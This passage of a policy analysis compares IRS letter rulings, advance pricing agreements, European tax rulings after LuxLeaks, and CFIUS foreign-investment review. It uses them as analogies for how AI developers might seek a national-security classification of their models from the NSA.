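The Taxpayer Advocate Service, which represents taxpayers' interests inside the IRS, makes a better argument that fees put off people with small sums at stake. In *The IRS Increases Cost of a Private Letter Ruling (PLR)*, it described a "vicious cycle" that arises because the agency sets the fee from its average cost per ruling. As an invented example, if the IRS handles 80 simple requests that cost it $20,000 each and 20 hard ones that cost it $80,000 each, the average is $32,000. If a fee of that size drives away half the simple requests, the average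 cost rises to $40,000. The next fee is then higher, which drives away more simple requests. Chief Counsel explained the 2021 increase by citing both fewer rulings and more complex ones, which fits this account.

A flat fee deters taxpayers with little money at stake, however doubtful their position is. An accountant quoted by Brady and Kallash-Kyler had clients who wanted clarity but found the fees prohibitive because there were "less dollars in dispute". The IRS has since partly addressed this complaint. A business with $5 million in gross income would have paid $38,000 in 2024 and now pays $9,775. The effect of this cut on requests from smaller firms would test the fee explanation better than the older figures do.

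### When the IRS stopped ruling on spin-offs

The IRS has sometimes limited the number of rulings by refusing to issue them. By the early 1990s it had curtailed advance rulings on several kinds of corporate transaction, according to The Tax Adviser, a magazine for tax practitioners. In 2013 it stopped ruling on whether a spin-off as a whole was tax-free, and it resumed in 2017 with a pilot programme. In the meantime, companies continued to spin off divisions, relying on opinions from their own lawyers, which is a form of self-classification.

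The IRS has since become much more willing to answer. The current procedure exempts spin-offs and certain other corporate deals from the ban on comfort rulings, so a company can now ask for reassurance about these deals even where the law is clear. In May 2026 it added a programme for "significant" issues. The Journal of Accountancy's *IRS establishes program for rulings on significant issues* reported that an issue qualifies if it is a specific legal question that bears on the deal and whose answer is not essentially free from doubt. The law blog Tax Controversy 360 noted that companies can ask about one such issue without seeking a ruling on the whole deal.

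These changes make low take-up harder to interpret. Some of the apparent reluctance among taxpayers was the agency declining to answer, but without counts from before and after each change, no one can tell how many rulings the refusals prevented. The same problem could arise with AI. If the NSA completed only two classifications in a year, outsiders could not tell whether two developers had asked or whether ten had asked and the staff had reached only two.

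### How an advance pricing agreement works

Multinational companies have a harder problem than most taxpayers because the same question comes back every year. Suppose a Japanese carmaker sells 100,000 cars a year to its own American subsidiary for $30,000 each. The group sets this price itself, and a higher price moves profit from the United States to Japan. Tax authorities require the price that unrelated companies would have agreed on, known as the arm's-length price, but reasonable experts can disagree about what that is. If the IRS decides that the price should have been $29,000, the subsidiary's taxable profit rises by $100 million a year, and it owes another $21 million a year at the 21% federal rate.

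An advance pricing agreement settles, before a dispute arises, how to calculate the prices that two units of a company charge each other. It typically sets a range of profit margins for the simpler unit, such as the American distributor, based on what comparable independent companies earn. If the distributor's margin falls outside the range, the company adjusts its reported income to bring the margin back within it.

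The IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2026) reprints the model advance pricing agreement in the annual report on the programme. Under the agreement, the IRS promises not to reconsider the agreed method. Examiners may still check that the company followed the agreement, that its statements were accurate and that its data and calculations were correct. The company files a report every year under penalties of perjury.

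Each agreement also lists its critical assumptions, chiefly that the company's business and accounting will remain materially the same. If an assumption fails, the IRS cancels the agreement unless both sides agree to revise it. A change in business results alone does not count as a failure. Under a letter ruling on a continuing arrangement, the taxpayer has to judge which facts were controlling, whereas the parties to an advance pricing agreement write down at least the main ones in advance. Similarly, the NSA could tell a developer that its model is not covered as long as its score on a named hacking test stays below a stated level and the developer does not train it further on certain kinds of data. The executive order neither mentions nor rules out such conditions.

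The process also protects a company's proposals about methods, but not the facts it hands over. Under the model agreement, the proposals count as statements in settlement negotiations, which the federal rules of evidence generally bar as proof of a disputed claim. The agreements stay confidential, unlike letter rulings, and a 1999 law requires the annual report of statistics about them.

### Applications, signatures and the backlog

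Companies filed 178 complete applications for advance pricing agreements in 2025, and 153 of these were bilateral, meaning that a foreign government would also be a party. The IRS signed 110 agreements. The fee for a new agreement is $121,600, or $57,500 for a small case.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete applications | 169 | 178 |
| Agreements signed | 142 | 110 |
| Median months to complete | 33.5 | 41.6 |
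| Staff at year end | 126 | 108 |

The 2025 column comes from the IRS. For 2024, the figure for applications comes from EY's *Annual APA report for 2025 indicates significant APA demand* (2026), the median from Orbitax's *U.S. IRS Releases APA Report Showing Increase in APA Applications*, and the figures for signed agreements and staff from Bloomberg Government's *IRS Advance Pricing Agreement Backlog Grew After Departures* (2026). Bloomberg Government linked the fall in signed agreements to cuts and departures at the agency. The office had signed 156 agreements in 2023.

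At the end of 2025, 622 applications for advance pricing agreements were pending, 543 of them bilateral. At that year's pace, the IRS would need more than five and a half years to clear them, even with no new applications. New bilateral agreements took a median of 46.4 months. Some of the delay is outside the IRS's control, because a bilateral case also needs the other government's agreement. Slightly less than half of the pending bilateral cases involved Japan or India. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Boosting Tax Dispute Talks With Difficult Jurisdictions* (2026) reported that the agency was rewriting its procedures and holding more informal talks with foreign tax authorities to speed up the process.

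Companies withdrew ten applications for advance pricing agreements in 2025, and 324 of the 3,633 filed since 1991, or about 9%. Negotiation probably explains much of this low withdrawal rate. A company that dislikes the IRS's first position can propose a different range or method, whereas someone seeking a letter ruling has less room to bargain over a question of law. The IRS has revoked or cancelled only 11 of the 2,676 agreements it has signed, and none in 2025.

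### Who applies

There is less evidence on which companies apply than on how many do. According to the annual report, wholesale and retail trade accounted for 32 agreements in 2025, services for 28 and manufacturing for 22. Historically, more than half of the agreements covered trade between a foreign parent and its American subsidiary, but in 2025 agreements with American parents were as common.

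The cost of an advance pricing agreement suggests that applicants tend to be large companies. The fee is the same for a group with $2 million of tax in dispute as for one with $200 million, unless the smaller group qualifies for the small-case rate, and both need economists to compare their profits with those of independent firms. This is an inference from prices, not from data on applicants' size. It doesn't show that size alone decides who applies, because large companies also have more trade between their own units to price.

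### Why companies accept the wait

The decision rule explains much of the difference between the two processes. The largest companies expect an audit whether or not they apply, so an application draws little extra attention to them. The accounting firm RSM, which has an interest in selling help with applications, also cites closer scrutiny of cross-border transactions by tax authorities around the world.

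The carmaker in the example has $21 million of possible tax at stake each year, so a five-year agreement settles $105 million. Transfer pricing cases are among the largest and most complex that the IRS's lawyers take to the Tax Court, and a dispute over one year's prices often carries over to the next.

The strongest reason to seek an advance pricing agreement is probably the risk that two governments will tax the same profit. If the IRS raises the subsidiary's profit by $100 million and Japan does not reduce the parent's profit to match, both countries tax that $100 million. A bilateral agreement prevents this because both governments accept the same method, whereas a letter ruling binds only the IRS. The risk of double taxation makes F, the loss from staying silent and being caught, clearly larger than d, the cost of the authority's answer, even if the IRS would have chosen the same price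 in an audit. For most domestic taxpayers, F and d are nearly equal. Companies' choices fit this explanation, since only 23 of the 178 applications in 2025 were for an agreement with the IRS alone.

Delay also hurts these companies less than it appears to. The carmaker keeps selling cars while its application is pending. The agreement can also apply to years before the requested term, as 23% of those signed in 2025 did. The agencies often add years to the end of the term too, so that a five-year agreement that took four years to negotiate does not expire soon after it is signed. The average term in 2025 was six years. Companies tend to return to the process. Half of the agreements signed in 2025 were renewals, as were about half of those pending, and this is better evidence of the agreements' value than advisers' claims.

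Unlike the carmaker, a developer that held back its model while waiting for the NSA's answer would lose sales each month, and perhaps its lead over competitors. A retroactive ruling could not restore either. If it released the model while waiting, its position would be more like the carmaker's, but the NSA would then be deciding on a model already in use.

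## European tax rulings before and after they were shared

The IRS publishes its letter rulings, but European tax authorities mostly kept theirs confidential until the mid-2010s, when EU governments agreed to share rulings on cross-border business with one another. The change offers a rough test of how much applicants value confidentiality. The number of rulings in Luxembourg fell by about 90% in five years, but companies still file more than 500 requests a year in the Netherlands.

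### Luxembourg under "Monsieur Ruling"

Before 2015, no Luxembourg statute set out how to get a tax ruling. *The Untold Tale of a Tax Rulings Haven* (Lederman, 2024) traces how Dutch tax advisers and the Big Four accounting firms helped a tiny tax office turn an informal practice into an industry. A single official, Marius Kohl, signed most of the rulings. The office charged no fee, while advisers reportedly earned about €50,000 per ruling.

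Luxembourg's corporate tax rate was about 29%, but a ruling could limit how much of a company's income counted as taxable profit. Under a 1989 circular, a company that borrowed from one part of its group and lent to another could report a taxable profit as low as 0.125% of the loans. On €1 billion of loans, that comes to €1.25 million of profit and about €360,000 of tax, even if €50 million of interest passed through the company. The tax scholar Omri Marian, whose work Lederman draws on, found margins as low as 0.015625% in leaked rulings, which would cut the tax on the same loans to about €45,000.

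Other countries bore much of the cost. If a French subsidiary pays interest to a Luxembourg company in the same group, it deducts the interest from its French profits, and Luxembourg taxes almost none of that interest. French officials might have challenged such an arrangement if they had known about the ruling. Richard Brooks, a former UK tax inspector who reviewed the leaked papers, said in the Center for Public Integrity's account that the countries losing money "don't know about it".

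On November 5, 2014, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published tax rulings leaked from the Luxembourg office of the accounting firm PwC. The leak, known as LuxLeaks, contained 548 rulings from 2002 to 2010 for about 340 companies, including Pepsi and IKEA, according to ICIJ's *Luxembourg Leaks*. PwC proposed the tax treatment, and Luxembourg's tax office approved it with a stamped and signed letter, which was legal there. In one case, Luxembourg agreed to tax only 0.25% of the non-dividend income that FedEx moved through its affiliates in the country.

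Lederman attributes the demand for rulings to an accommodating tax office, advisers' trust that the government would honour its answers, and secrecy. All three changed at around the same time, so it is hard to isolate the effect of secrecy.

### Who sees a ruling now

Luxembourg passed a law on rulings in December 2014. A commission of five officials now reviews business requests, a ruling lasts at most five years, and applicants pay a fee of €3,000 to €10,000, which they do not get back if they withdraw. The tax administration, the Administration des contributions directes, wrote in its *Rapport d’activité 2014* that the law had coincided with LuxLeaks by chance. The finance minister did submit the bill three weeks before the leak, but that was one day after ICIJ had sent him detailed questions, and Lederman thinks he almost certainly knew of the investigation.

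EU governments went further with a directive adopted in December 2015 and applied from January 2017. Tax authorities now enter their cross-border rulings and pricing agreements in a central directory open to the authorities of every member state. An authority that finds something of interest can request the full text and start an audit. A parallel standard from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, extends the exchange to countries outside the EU, including the United States.

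The exchange also covers many older rulings, so a company could not keep an existing deal secret by declining to renew it. By mid-2021, the Luxembourg Government (2021) had counted about 11,500 exchanges, about 10,600 of them for rulings from before 2016.

The public learns nothing from this. In the Netherlands, a specialist team in Rotterdam used to handle many of the requests. The government reformed the system in July 2019 and began publishing an anonymous summary of every international ruling, as well as of requests that the authority refused or the company withdrew. The reform also restricted who can apply. According to *Rulings met een internationaal karakter*, the annual report on rulings from the Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst), an applicant's group needs real business operations in the country, and saving tax can't be the decisive reason for the transaction. A central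 panel checks every request a second time.

### How far the numbers fell

The Luxembourg figures below are decisions, favourable or not, on both general rulings and pricing agreements.

| Year | Decisions | Share favourable |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 726 | 83% |
| 2016 | 570 | 84% |
| 2017 | 260 | 85% |
| 2018 | 148 | 79% |
| 2019 | 95 | 74% |
| 2020 | 72 | 61% |
| 2021 | 84 | 69% |
| 2022 | 67 | 69% |
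| 2024 | 32 | 84% |
| 2025 | 47 | 83% |

The figures up to 2020 come from the Luxembourg Government, those for 2021 and 2022 from the local news outlet Delano, and the last two from the Administration des contributions directes' *Rapport annuel 2025*. Earlier years can only be estimated roughly. Delano reported that the OECD counted about 5,600 agreements between January 2010 and March 2016. Subtracting the 599 favourable decisions of 2015 and a share for early 2016 leaves a little under 1,000 a year from 2010 to 2014.

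Because decisions lag behind requests, 320 of the 726 decisions made in 2015 answered requests from earlier years, according to the Administration des contributions directes' *Rapport d'activité*. Fees are a better guide to demand, because the office bills each business applicant soon after the request arrives. It billed €6.3 million for requests filed in 2015, which means at least 631 requests, since each fee was no more than €10,000. For 2025 it billed €370,000, which means at most 123 requests, since each fee was at least €3,000.

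LuxLeaks alone did not drive companies away. Hundreds applied for rulings the following year, and paid a new fee to do so. Decisions fell most steeply in 2017, the directive's first year, by 54%. Demand for pricing agreements collapsed sooner. In 2016 Luxembourg decided 118 of these cases and companies withdrew another 19, but only 37 new requests came in, according to European Commission figures in Delano (2018). By then the directive had passed, and companies knew that other governments would see what they filed.

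### Other reasons for the fall

The 2017 US tax reform cut the federal corporate rate from 35% to 21% and began taxing some of the profits that American groups had kept in low-tax places. The reform probably reduced their interest in Luxembourg, but by the time Congress passed it in December 2017, Luxembourg's annual decisions had already fallen by 64% from 2015.

Tighter anti-avoidance rules are a more serious rival explanation. EU countries agreed in 2016 to limit interest deductions and later agreed to close loopholes that arise when two countries classify the same company or payment differently. Most of these rules took effect from 2019. A company has no reason to seek a ruling on a structure that no longer saves tax. But new rules also create uncertainty, which leads companies to request rulings. The Belastingdienst observes that companies make more requests in the first years after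 new legislation, and in 2025 it received several about the new minimum tax. Luxembourg's rulings now deal partly with its anti-avoidance rules.

Luxembourg also replaced its transfer pricing guidance for finance companies from January 2017 and ended the effect of pricing agreements made under the old guidance, which probably explains part of that year's fall. A later law cancelled every ruling from before 2015 as of January 1, 2020. Companies that still wanted the certainty those rulings gave should have rushed to replace them, but Luxembourg made 95 decisions in 2019 and 72 in 2020.

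The end of secrecy would have had this effect even without the other changes, because it made rulings risky. Suppose a ruling saves a company €2 million in Luxembourg tax disputes, but sharing it creates a one in five chance that another country claims €15 million. The expected loss is €3 million, so the company does better without the ruling. This loss belongs in k, the cost of asking, in the decision rule set out earlier, but its size depends on what the company has to hide from other countries.

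### Why Dutch companies kept asking

Dutch companies filed 559 requests for tax rulings in 2022, 586 in 2023, 583 in 2024 and 528 in 2025, according to the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority. All these years follow the reform, so the figures can't show whether it reduced demand at the time. But hundreds of applicants a year accept that their rulings will be shared with foreign tax authorities and summarized publicly.

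The Dutch conditions help explain why. A company with real operations in the Netherlands can justify to anyone why it pays tax there. Nearly a third of the requests in 2025 concerned the innovation box, a tax break for profits from research and development. The value of that break doesn't depend on keeping it from other governments, so a company that asks how it applies loses little when the German tax office reads the answer.

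The comparison is limited because the Dutch economy is much larger and the reform excluded many applicants like those that used Luxembourg. But it suggests that sharing mainly drives away applicants whose gain depended on secrecy. Those applicants seem to have made up most of the market in Luxembourg.

Companies have also continued to withdraw requests since disclosure began. In 2025, Dutch companies withdrew 65 requests, while the tax authority, the Belastingdienst, refused only 11. Avoiding publicity might be the main motive in the United States, but it can't be in the Netherlands, where the Belastingdienst also publishes a summary of each withdrawn request. A company that withdraws still avoids a formal decision against it.

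Some applicants may have looked for a way to consult tax officials without creating a ruling that could be shared. In 2021 the Tax Justice Network's *EU and OECD half-measures fail to detect Luxembourg’s shadow tax rulings* set out an allegation, developed with several European newspapers, that advisers were sending Luxembourg officials "information letters" and getting informal approval. The Luxembourg Government called the claims false in its *LuxLetters* statement. It accepts that taxpayers send such letters and meet officials, but makes visitors sign a form agreeing that neither what officials say nor their silence binds the administration.

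Lederman doubts that many large multinationals would treat an assurance the government could disown as a ruling. But the allegation points to a weakness in the directive, which covers only answers on which the recipient "is entitled to rely" and so leaves out informal assurances. A rule that requires agencies to share binding answers gives firms a reason to settle for non-binding ones, and the same could happen if AI developers expected the NSA to pass on its formal classifications to other agencies.

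### When another authority rejects the ruling

Sharing rulings exposed companies to authorities that had never agreed to them. EU law bars governments from favouring particular companies with public money or tax breaks, a practice it calls state aid, and the European Commission enforces the ban. A ruling that lets one company pay less tax than the normal rules require can count as aid. The Commission can then order the government to recover the unpaid tax, even if the government thinks its ruling was correct.

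Apple's Irish tax rulings did little to protect it from a later demand for unpaid tax. Two Apple companies incorporated in Ireland held the rights to use the group's intellectual property outside the Americas. In 1991 and 2007, the Irish tax authority issued rulings accepting a method that attributed only a small part of their profits to their Irish branches. The rest went to "head offices" that had no staff or premises and paid almost no tax anywhere. In 2016 the Commission decided that the rulings were illegal aid and ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion from Apple, plus interest, for 2003 to 2014.

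Ireland did not want the money and challenged the decision alongside Apple. The EU's General Court annulled it in 2020, finding that the Commission had not proved its case. On September 10, 2024, the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and issued a final ruling upholding the Commission's decision. It agreed that the profits from the intellectual property belonged to the Irish branches, because the head offices had done nothing to earn them. Apple had to pay even though it had relied on tax rulings that the issuing authority defended throughout the case.

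The Commission lost a similar case against Amazon. In October 2017 it ordered Luxembourg to recover about €250 million over a 2003 tax ruling. The General Court annulled the order in 2021, and the Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal in December 2023, six years after the order. The Commission had tested the ruling against the OECD's guidelines on pricing between companies in the same group without showing that Luxembourg had made them part of its own tax law. A ruling can therefore stand if it fits the national law of its time.

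In Luxembourg, a ruling now stops binding the tax administration if it turns out to conflict with national, EU or international law, so the company bears the risk that the official misjudged the law. Two Commission investigations into Dutch rulings, which began in 2017 and 2019, were still open when the Belastingdienst published its report for 2025. An applicant can check that it described its facts correctly, as the IRS also requires, but it is much less able to predict how a different authority will read the law years later.

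In these cases, asking for a ruling also created some of the company's legal risk. The Commission has to identify a measure by which the state favoured a company, and a signed ruling is a convenient one. A company that used the same structure but filed its return without a ruling might have left the Commission less to challenge.

The reliable remedy is a bilateral pricing agreement, in which the second authority also agrees, but getting one is slow. Dutch applicants that obtained one in 2025 waited 39 months, compared with 11 for an agreement with the Dutch authority alone. Likewise, if the NSA told a developer that its model was not covered, the Commerce Department or a foreign regulator could still reach its own conclusion about the same model.

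## Foreign investment review and the power to reopen deals

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. Filing is voluntary for most deals, but CFIUS can call in a deal that was never filed, even years after it closed, and the buyer can lose the business. Once CFIUS has cleared a deal, it can hardly ever reopen it, which gives the parties a safe harbour. Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA no call-in power and AI developers no safe harbour, so the CFIUS record helps to show how much those two features matter.

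### Declarations and notices

CFIUS covers purchases that give a foreign buyer control of a US business, smaller stakes in some businesses with sensitive technology, infrastructure or personal data, and some purchases of land near military sites. The buyer and the business usually file together, using one of two forms.

The shorter form, a declaration, is free, and the committee must respond within 30 days. CFIUS's *Declarations* explains that parties use it to seek a letter that limits later reviews. The committee can clear the deal, ask for the longer form, open a review on its own, or tell the parties it cannot reach a conclusion from what they sent. In that last case, the parties may file the longer form or close the deal without the letter.

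The fee for a notice, the longer form, depends on the value of the deal. It is zero for deals below $500,000, $75,000 for a $100 million deal, and $300,000 for deals worth $750 million or more. Parties normally send a draft first. In 2025 staff took about five business days to comment on a draft and about three more to accept the final version, according to CFIUS's annual report for that year. If the parties concede that their deal falls within the committee's jurisdiction, the law requires staff to respond within ten business days. This deadline rewards parties for classifying the deal themselves, which spares the committee an argument about jurisdiction.

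Once staff accept a notice, the committee has 45 days to review it and can take another 45 to investigate. It can add 15 days in extraordinary circumstances, as it did with eight notices in 2025. If it refers the deal to the president, he has 15 days to decide, so the longest case should take 120 days. Gaps in government funding suspend these deadlines, however. The shutdown in late 2025 and two partial ones in early 2026 suspended them for more than 120 days in total.

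### What clearance protects

A deal that CFIUS clears receives a safe harbour, so neither the committee nor the president will review it again. The main exceptions are for parties that gave the committee materially false information or materially broke an agreement they made to win approval. *The CFIUS Non-Notified Docket*, a law firm article on Mondaq, treats this protection as the incentive that has sustained voluntary filing from the start.

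The safe harbour a foreign buyer gets from investment review is stronger than the protection of a US tax ruling, which the IRS can revoke for the future if its views change. The buyer keeps its safe harbour even if a new administration takes a harsher view of its home country. This protection is also easier to give, because the purchase of a company is a single event with fixed terms, while an AI model in training keeps changing. The closest equivalent for a developer would be a classification decision on one frozen version of a model.

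The law also requires CFIUS to keep the parties' submissions confidential, including the fact that they filed. Officials may share information with allied governments for national security purposes, and the president must announce any decision he makes on a deal. Otherwise a company can ask for review without its competitors finding out from the government. These protections go further than those in the AI order, which may not cover the request itself.

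The committee sometimes attaches conditions to clearance. In 2025 it cleared 15 notices only after the parties signed an agreement to reduce a security risk or were ordered to reduce it. Such terms can bar the buyer from certain technical information, require it to keep data or facilities in the United States, or put a government-approved security officer inside the company. Officials made 40 site visits that year to check on these terms, and the committee was monitoring 234 sets of them at the end of the year. A buyer that files therefore accepts some risk of lasting supervision in exchange for an end to the uncertainty.

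### What awaits a deal that nobody filed

CFIUS staff look for unfiled deals in commercial databases, press reports, classified reporting, tips from the public and referrals from other agencies. If a deal looks sensitive, they ask the parties for information. If the answers suggest that the committee has jurisdiction and the deal may raise security concerns, they ask the parties to file. Parties can refuse, but any member agency can then start a review without a filing. According to the CFIUS website, this power covers any deal within the committee's jurisdiction that the parties did not file and that has no safe harbour. US law sets no final deadline for using it, and law firms warn clients, for example in an article on JD Supra, that the committee has reviewed deals that closed years earlier.

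The committee has put more people on this work. McGaughey wrote in *Nowhere to Hide* that parties to sensitive deals could no longer hide by refusing to file. He had helped build the Treasury team that searches for such deals, but by then he was a partner at a law firm that advises the companies the team contacts. In November 2024 the Treasury also strengthened the committee's power to demand information and raised the maximum penalties, according to the CFIUS report for that year.

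The NSA can look for capable models that nobody referred, but the AI order gives it no counterpart to the steps that follow.

### Ralls and the Oregon wind farms

Ralls Corporation, an American company owned by two executives of the Chinese manufacturer Sany, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon in March 2012 and planned to use Sany's turbines there. The sites were in and around restricted airspace that the US Navy used for training. Ralls did not file for foreign investment review until about three months after it closed the purchase, when officials had already taken an interest in the deal.

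In July CFIUS ordered Ralls to stop construction. On September 28, President Barack Obama ordered the company to sell the projects within 90 days and to remove what it had put on the sites. No president had blocked a deal under this law since 1990.

Ralls sued. The law prevents courts from second-guessing a president's judgment that a deal threatens national security, but in July 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington held that it could still examine the procedure. It found that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process, and that officials should have told the company what action they were considering, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The judges rejected the government's argument that Ralls gave up these rights by closing the deal without filing first, because the rules allow parties to file after closing.

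The ruling did not give Ralls its wind farms back. The two sides settled in 2015, and Ralls agreed to sell. Under the decision, buyers who don't notify the government of a deal keep their right to a fair procedure, but they can still lose the asset. The decision would probably help an AI developer less. Ralls won because the president took away property it owned, and a developer whose model receives a label still owns the model. The developer's case would be stronger if officials used the label to stop it from selling the model.

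### ByteDance and Musical.ly

In November 2017 the Chinese company ByteDance agreed to buy Musical.ly, a video app popular with American teenagers, for a reported price of up to $1 billion. Musical.ly was based in Shanghai, which may help explain why ByteDance did not file for review, but it also had an office in California and millions of American users. In August 2018 ByteDance merged the app into its own product, TikTok.

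News organisations reported in November 2019 that CFIUS had opened a review of the purchase. On August 14, 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the assets supporting TikTok's American business and to give up data it had collected from American users. The order threatened a business much larger than the app ByteDance had bought, and one it had built mostly on its own technology.

The delay also made things harder for the government. TikTok had about 100 million American users by then. ByteDance challenged the order in court, officials kept extending the deadline, and the Biden administration negotiated over security terms for years without enforcing a sale. Congress passed a separate law in 2024 that required ByteDance to sell the app or see it banned. In January 2026 ByteDance transferred control of the American business to a joint venture in which it kept just under 20%.

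A late review can cost a company far more than an early one, but the company may also gain bargaining power as customers come to depend on its product.

### How likely an unfiled deal is to come back

The table gives the committee's recent workload.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | 154 | 109 | 116 | 140 |
| Declarations cleared | 90 | 83 | 91 | 92 |
| Notices | 286 | 233 | 209 | 207 |
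| Notices that went to investigation | 163 | 128 | 116 | 114 |
| Notices withdrawn | 88 | 57 | 49 | 61 |
| Presidential decisions | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Inquiries into unfiled deals | 84 | 60 | 76 | 62 |
| Share of inquiries that led to a request to file | 13% | 21% | 16% | 15% |

The figures on unfiled deals before 2025 come from Cleary Gottlieb's *CFIUS Releases 2024 Annual Report* (2025), and the rest come from CFIUS. The fall in inquiries in 2025 is probably weak evidence about policy, because Clifford Chance (2026) thinks it likely reflects the shutdown, which disrupted the committee's work for about six weeks.

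CFIUS identified "thousands" of potential unfiled deals in 2025. It investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked the parties to file in nine cases. In two more, the parties filed after hearing from the committee but before it formally asked. If "thousands" means 3,000, about one in 50 of these deals led to an official inquiry and one in 330 to a formal request to file.

Such an average is misleading because officials don't choose deals at random. A Chinese purchase of a chip designer faces far more risk than a foreign purchase of a bakery chain, which faces almost none. Small deals aren't well protected either. Officials have inquired about some venture investments of less than $1 million, where answering their questions can account for a large part of the deal's cost.

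The loss from a forced sale can also be very large, so even a small chance of one is enough to make some buyers file. As an invented example, suppose a buyer pays $100 million for a company, thinks there is a 2% chance that the government will later make it sell, and would lose $40 million if that happened. Its expected loss from not filing is $800,000, compared with a $75,000 filing fee plus lawyers' bills. If it thinks the chance is one in 10,000, the expected loss is $4,000 and it has no reason to file. In the earlier formula, a large F makes up for a small q, but only for buyers who see a real risk of a forced sale.

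The filings broadly fit this reasoning. More than half of the notices over the past ten years went on to an investigation, which suggests that buyers who pay for a full review tend to have deals that need one. Buyers also seem to know which form suits them. In 2025, British investors filed 11 declarations and six notices, while Chinese investors filed five declarations and 33 notices. A declaration makes sense only for a buyer who expects easy clearance, because if it fails, the parties have lost 30 days and must start a 45-day review. It therefore saves time on average only if the chance of clearance is above two thirds. The committee cleared 78% of declarations in 2024 and 66% (92 of 140) in 2025, while the number that ended in a request for a full notice rose from 17 to 36.

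Buyers that don't report a deal for review are sometimes forced to undo it years later. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Chinese-owned company Suirui to sell Jupiter Systems, an American maker of video display equipment that it had bought in 2020.

### Withdrawing and refiling

Parties withdrew 61 of the 207 notices in 2025, or 29%, but filed a new notice in 51 of those cases, 37 of them in the same year. In most instances the committee had told the parties that the deal posed a security risk, and they wanted more time to consider the committee's terms. A new notice starts a new 45-day review, so parties withdraw and refile mainly to extend a negotiation that the law would otherwise end.

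The other ten withdrawals ended the deal. In three, the parties gave commercial reasons. In seven, either the committee found no terms that would remove the risk, or the parties rejected the terms it proposed. These cases are closer to that of a taxpayer that withdraws a request to avoid an adverse ruling. The parties avoided a public order from the president, who issued only two for deals in that year's caseload.

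However, a company cannot escape the committee by withdrawing. Once CFIUS has accepted a notice, the parties need its permission to withdraw, and it can impose conditions that last until they have abandoned the deal. It did so in letters approving five withdrawals in 2025, and reached agreements with the parties to two other abandoned deals. An AI developer, by contrast, could probably withdraw a request to the NSA without permission and release its model the next day.

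Refiling also distorts the statistics. Investors from China filed the most notices in 2025, but when CFIUS counted each deal once, the leaders were Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada. Chinese buyers' deals were presumably refiled more often than others. The committee also said it cleared 67% of deals in the first stage, but the share is nearer half if every filing is counted separately. To measure take-up of AI model designation, outsiders would need to know whether officials were counting models, versions or requests.

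### Why Congress made some filings mandatory

Before 2018, the system depended on parties filing voluntarily, backed by the power to reopen deals. But a buyer working for a foreign government might well prefer not to file, since filing would draw attention to the purpose of the purchase. Foreign investors were also taking small stakes in technology start-ups, which could give them access to technical information without the control that would have brought the deal under CFIUS.

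Members of Congress who wanted change pointed to investments by foreign state-owned companies, to leading-edge technologies and to sensitive personal data. According to the Congressional Research Service (2020), they supported mandatory approval for some of these deals. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of August 2018 gave CFIUS authority over some investments that do not give the buyer control, created the short declaration, and made filing compulsory in two situations. The first is a deal in which a buyer partly or wholly owned by a foreign government, with that government's interest being substantial, takes a substantial interest in a sensitive US business. The second, which Congress left regulators to define, covers certain investments in businesses that make or develop critical technologies.

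The parties must work out for themselves whether the duty applies. The law firm Pearl Cohen warns that failure to file can bring a penalty of up to $5 million or the full value of the deal, whichever is greater. The test for critical technologies refers to published US export control rules, so a competent lawyer can usually find the answer. A compulsory version of the AI order would be harder to run, because developers cannot look up the threshold. Congress would have to publish a proxy, such as computing power used in training, or require every large developer to submit its models.

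Some investors from a few close allies are exempt from compulsory filing, according to CFIUS's background material on the law. In 2025 the committee formally found two failures to make a compulsory filing and was still investigating others that companies had self-reported.

Parties kept filing voluntarily after the 2018 law made some filings compulsory. They described only 51 of their 140 declarations in 2025 as compulsory. They also filed an average of 216 notices a year from 2023 to 2025, close to the 213 a year from 2016 to 2018. Some of the recent notices may have been compulsory, because parties can meet the requirement with a notice, and CFIUS does not publish how many did. The 2018 law widened the range of deals that parties can file too, so the figures can't show whether voluntary filing rose or fell among the deals already covered. The Treasury seems unsure what leads parties to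 file. In February 2026 it asked the public what factors parties consider when deciding whether to file and in which form.

### A fast track for known investors

That question appeared in the Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), which set out plans for a faster process for frequent investors from friendly countries. President Trump called for a fast track in February 2025. The Treasury announced the programme that May and has since tested it with a sample of investors that file often. Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* that the pre-vetting process was still some way off in September 2026.

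An investor in the programme would answer a long questionnaire before it had a deal to file. It would name everyone with more than a 5% interest in it, describe its directors and how it makes investment decisions, and explain its ties to countries that the administration treats as adversaries, such as China and Russia. CFIUS would keep the answers confidential. When the investor filed a deal, staff would already know who it was and could concentrate on the target.

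The proposed entry conditions are strict. An investor must have submitted at least three separate deals in the past three years and expect to submit another within a year. It cannot be headquartered in an adversary country, have an officer or director who is a national of one, or let an adversary government own more than 10% of it. It also cannot knowingly use equipment from companies on certain US government blacklists, a condition that could exclude many large firms if the Treasury applies it literally. Investors must decide for themselves whether they meet the conditions, because CFIUS does not plan to advise on individual cases.

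The programme does not promise participants any particular outcome. CFIUS says on its website that the programme will change neither its jurisdiction nor the statutory process, so the main benefit is a quicker and less repetitive review. Investors who file often benefit most. A pension fund that buys into American companies every few months could save a good deal of time, while an industrial company making its only American purchase in a decade would not qualify.

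The condition about past filings gives investors a further incentive to file, because an investor that did not report its earlier deals cannot join. Each filing now also counts towards easier treatment later. The NSA could offer AI developers something similar under the present order, for example by examining a company's security and testing practices once and then answering faster about each new model. This would suit a company that releases several models a year better than a small developer with one.

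### The UK's two routes

The National Security and Investment Act 2021, which took full effect in January 2022, combines compulsory and voluntary notification. It covers British buyers as well as foreign ones. A buyer that takes more than 25% of a company active in one of 17 sensitive areas, including AI, defence and energy, must notify the government and wait for approval. A buyer whose deal falls within the Act but outside the compulsory rules can choose whether to notify.

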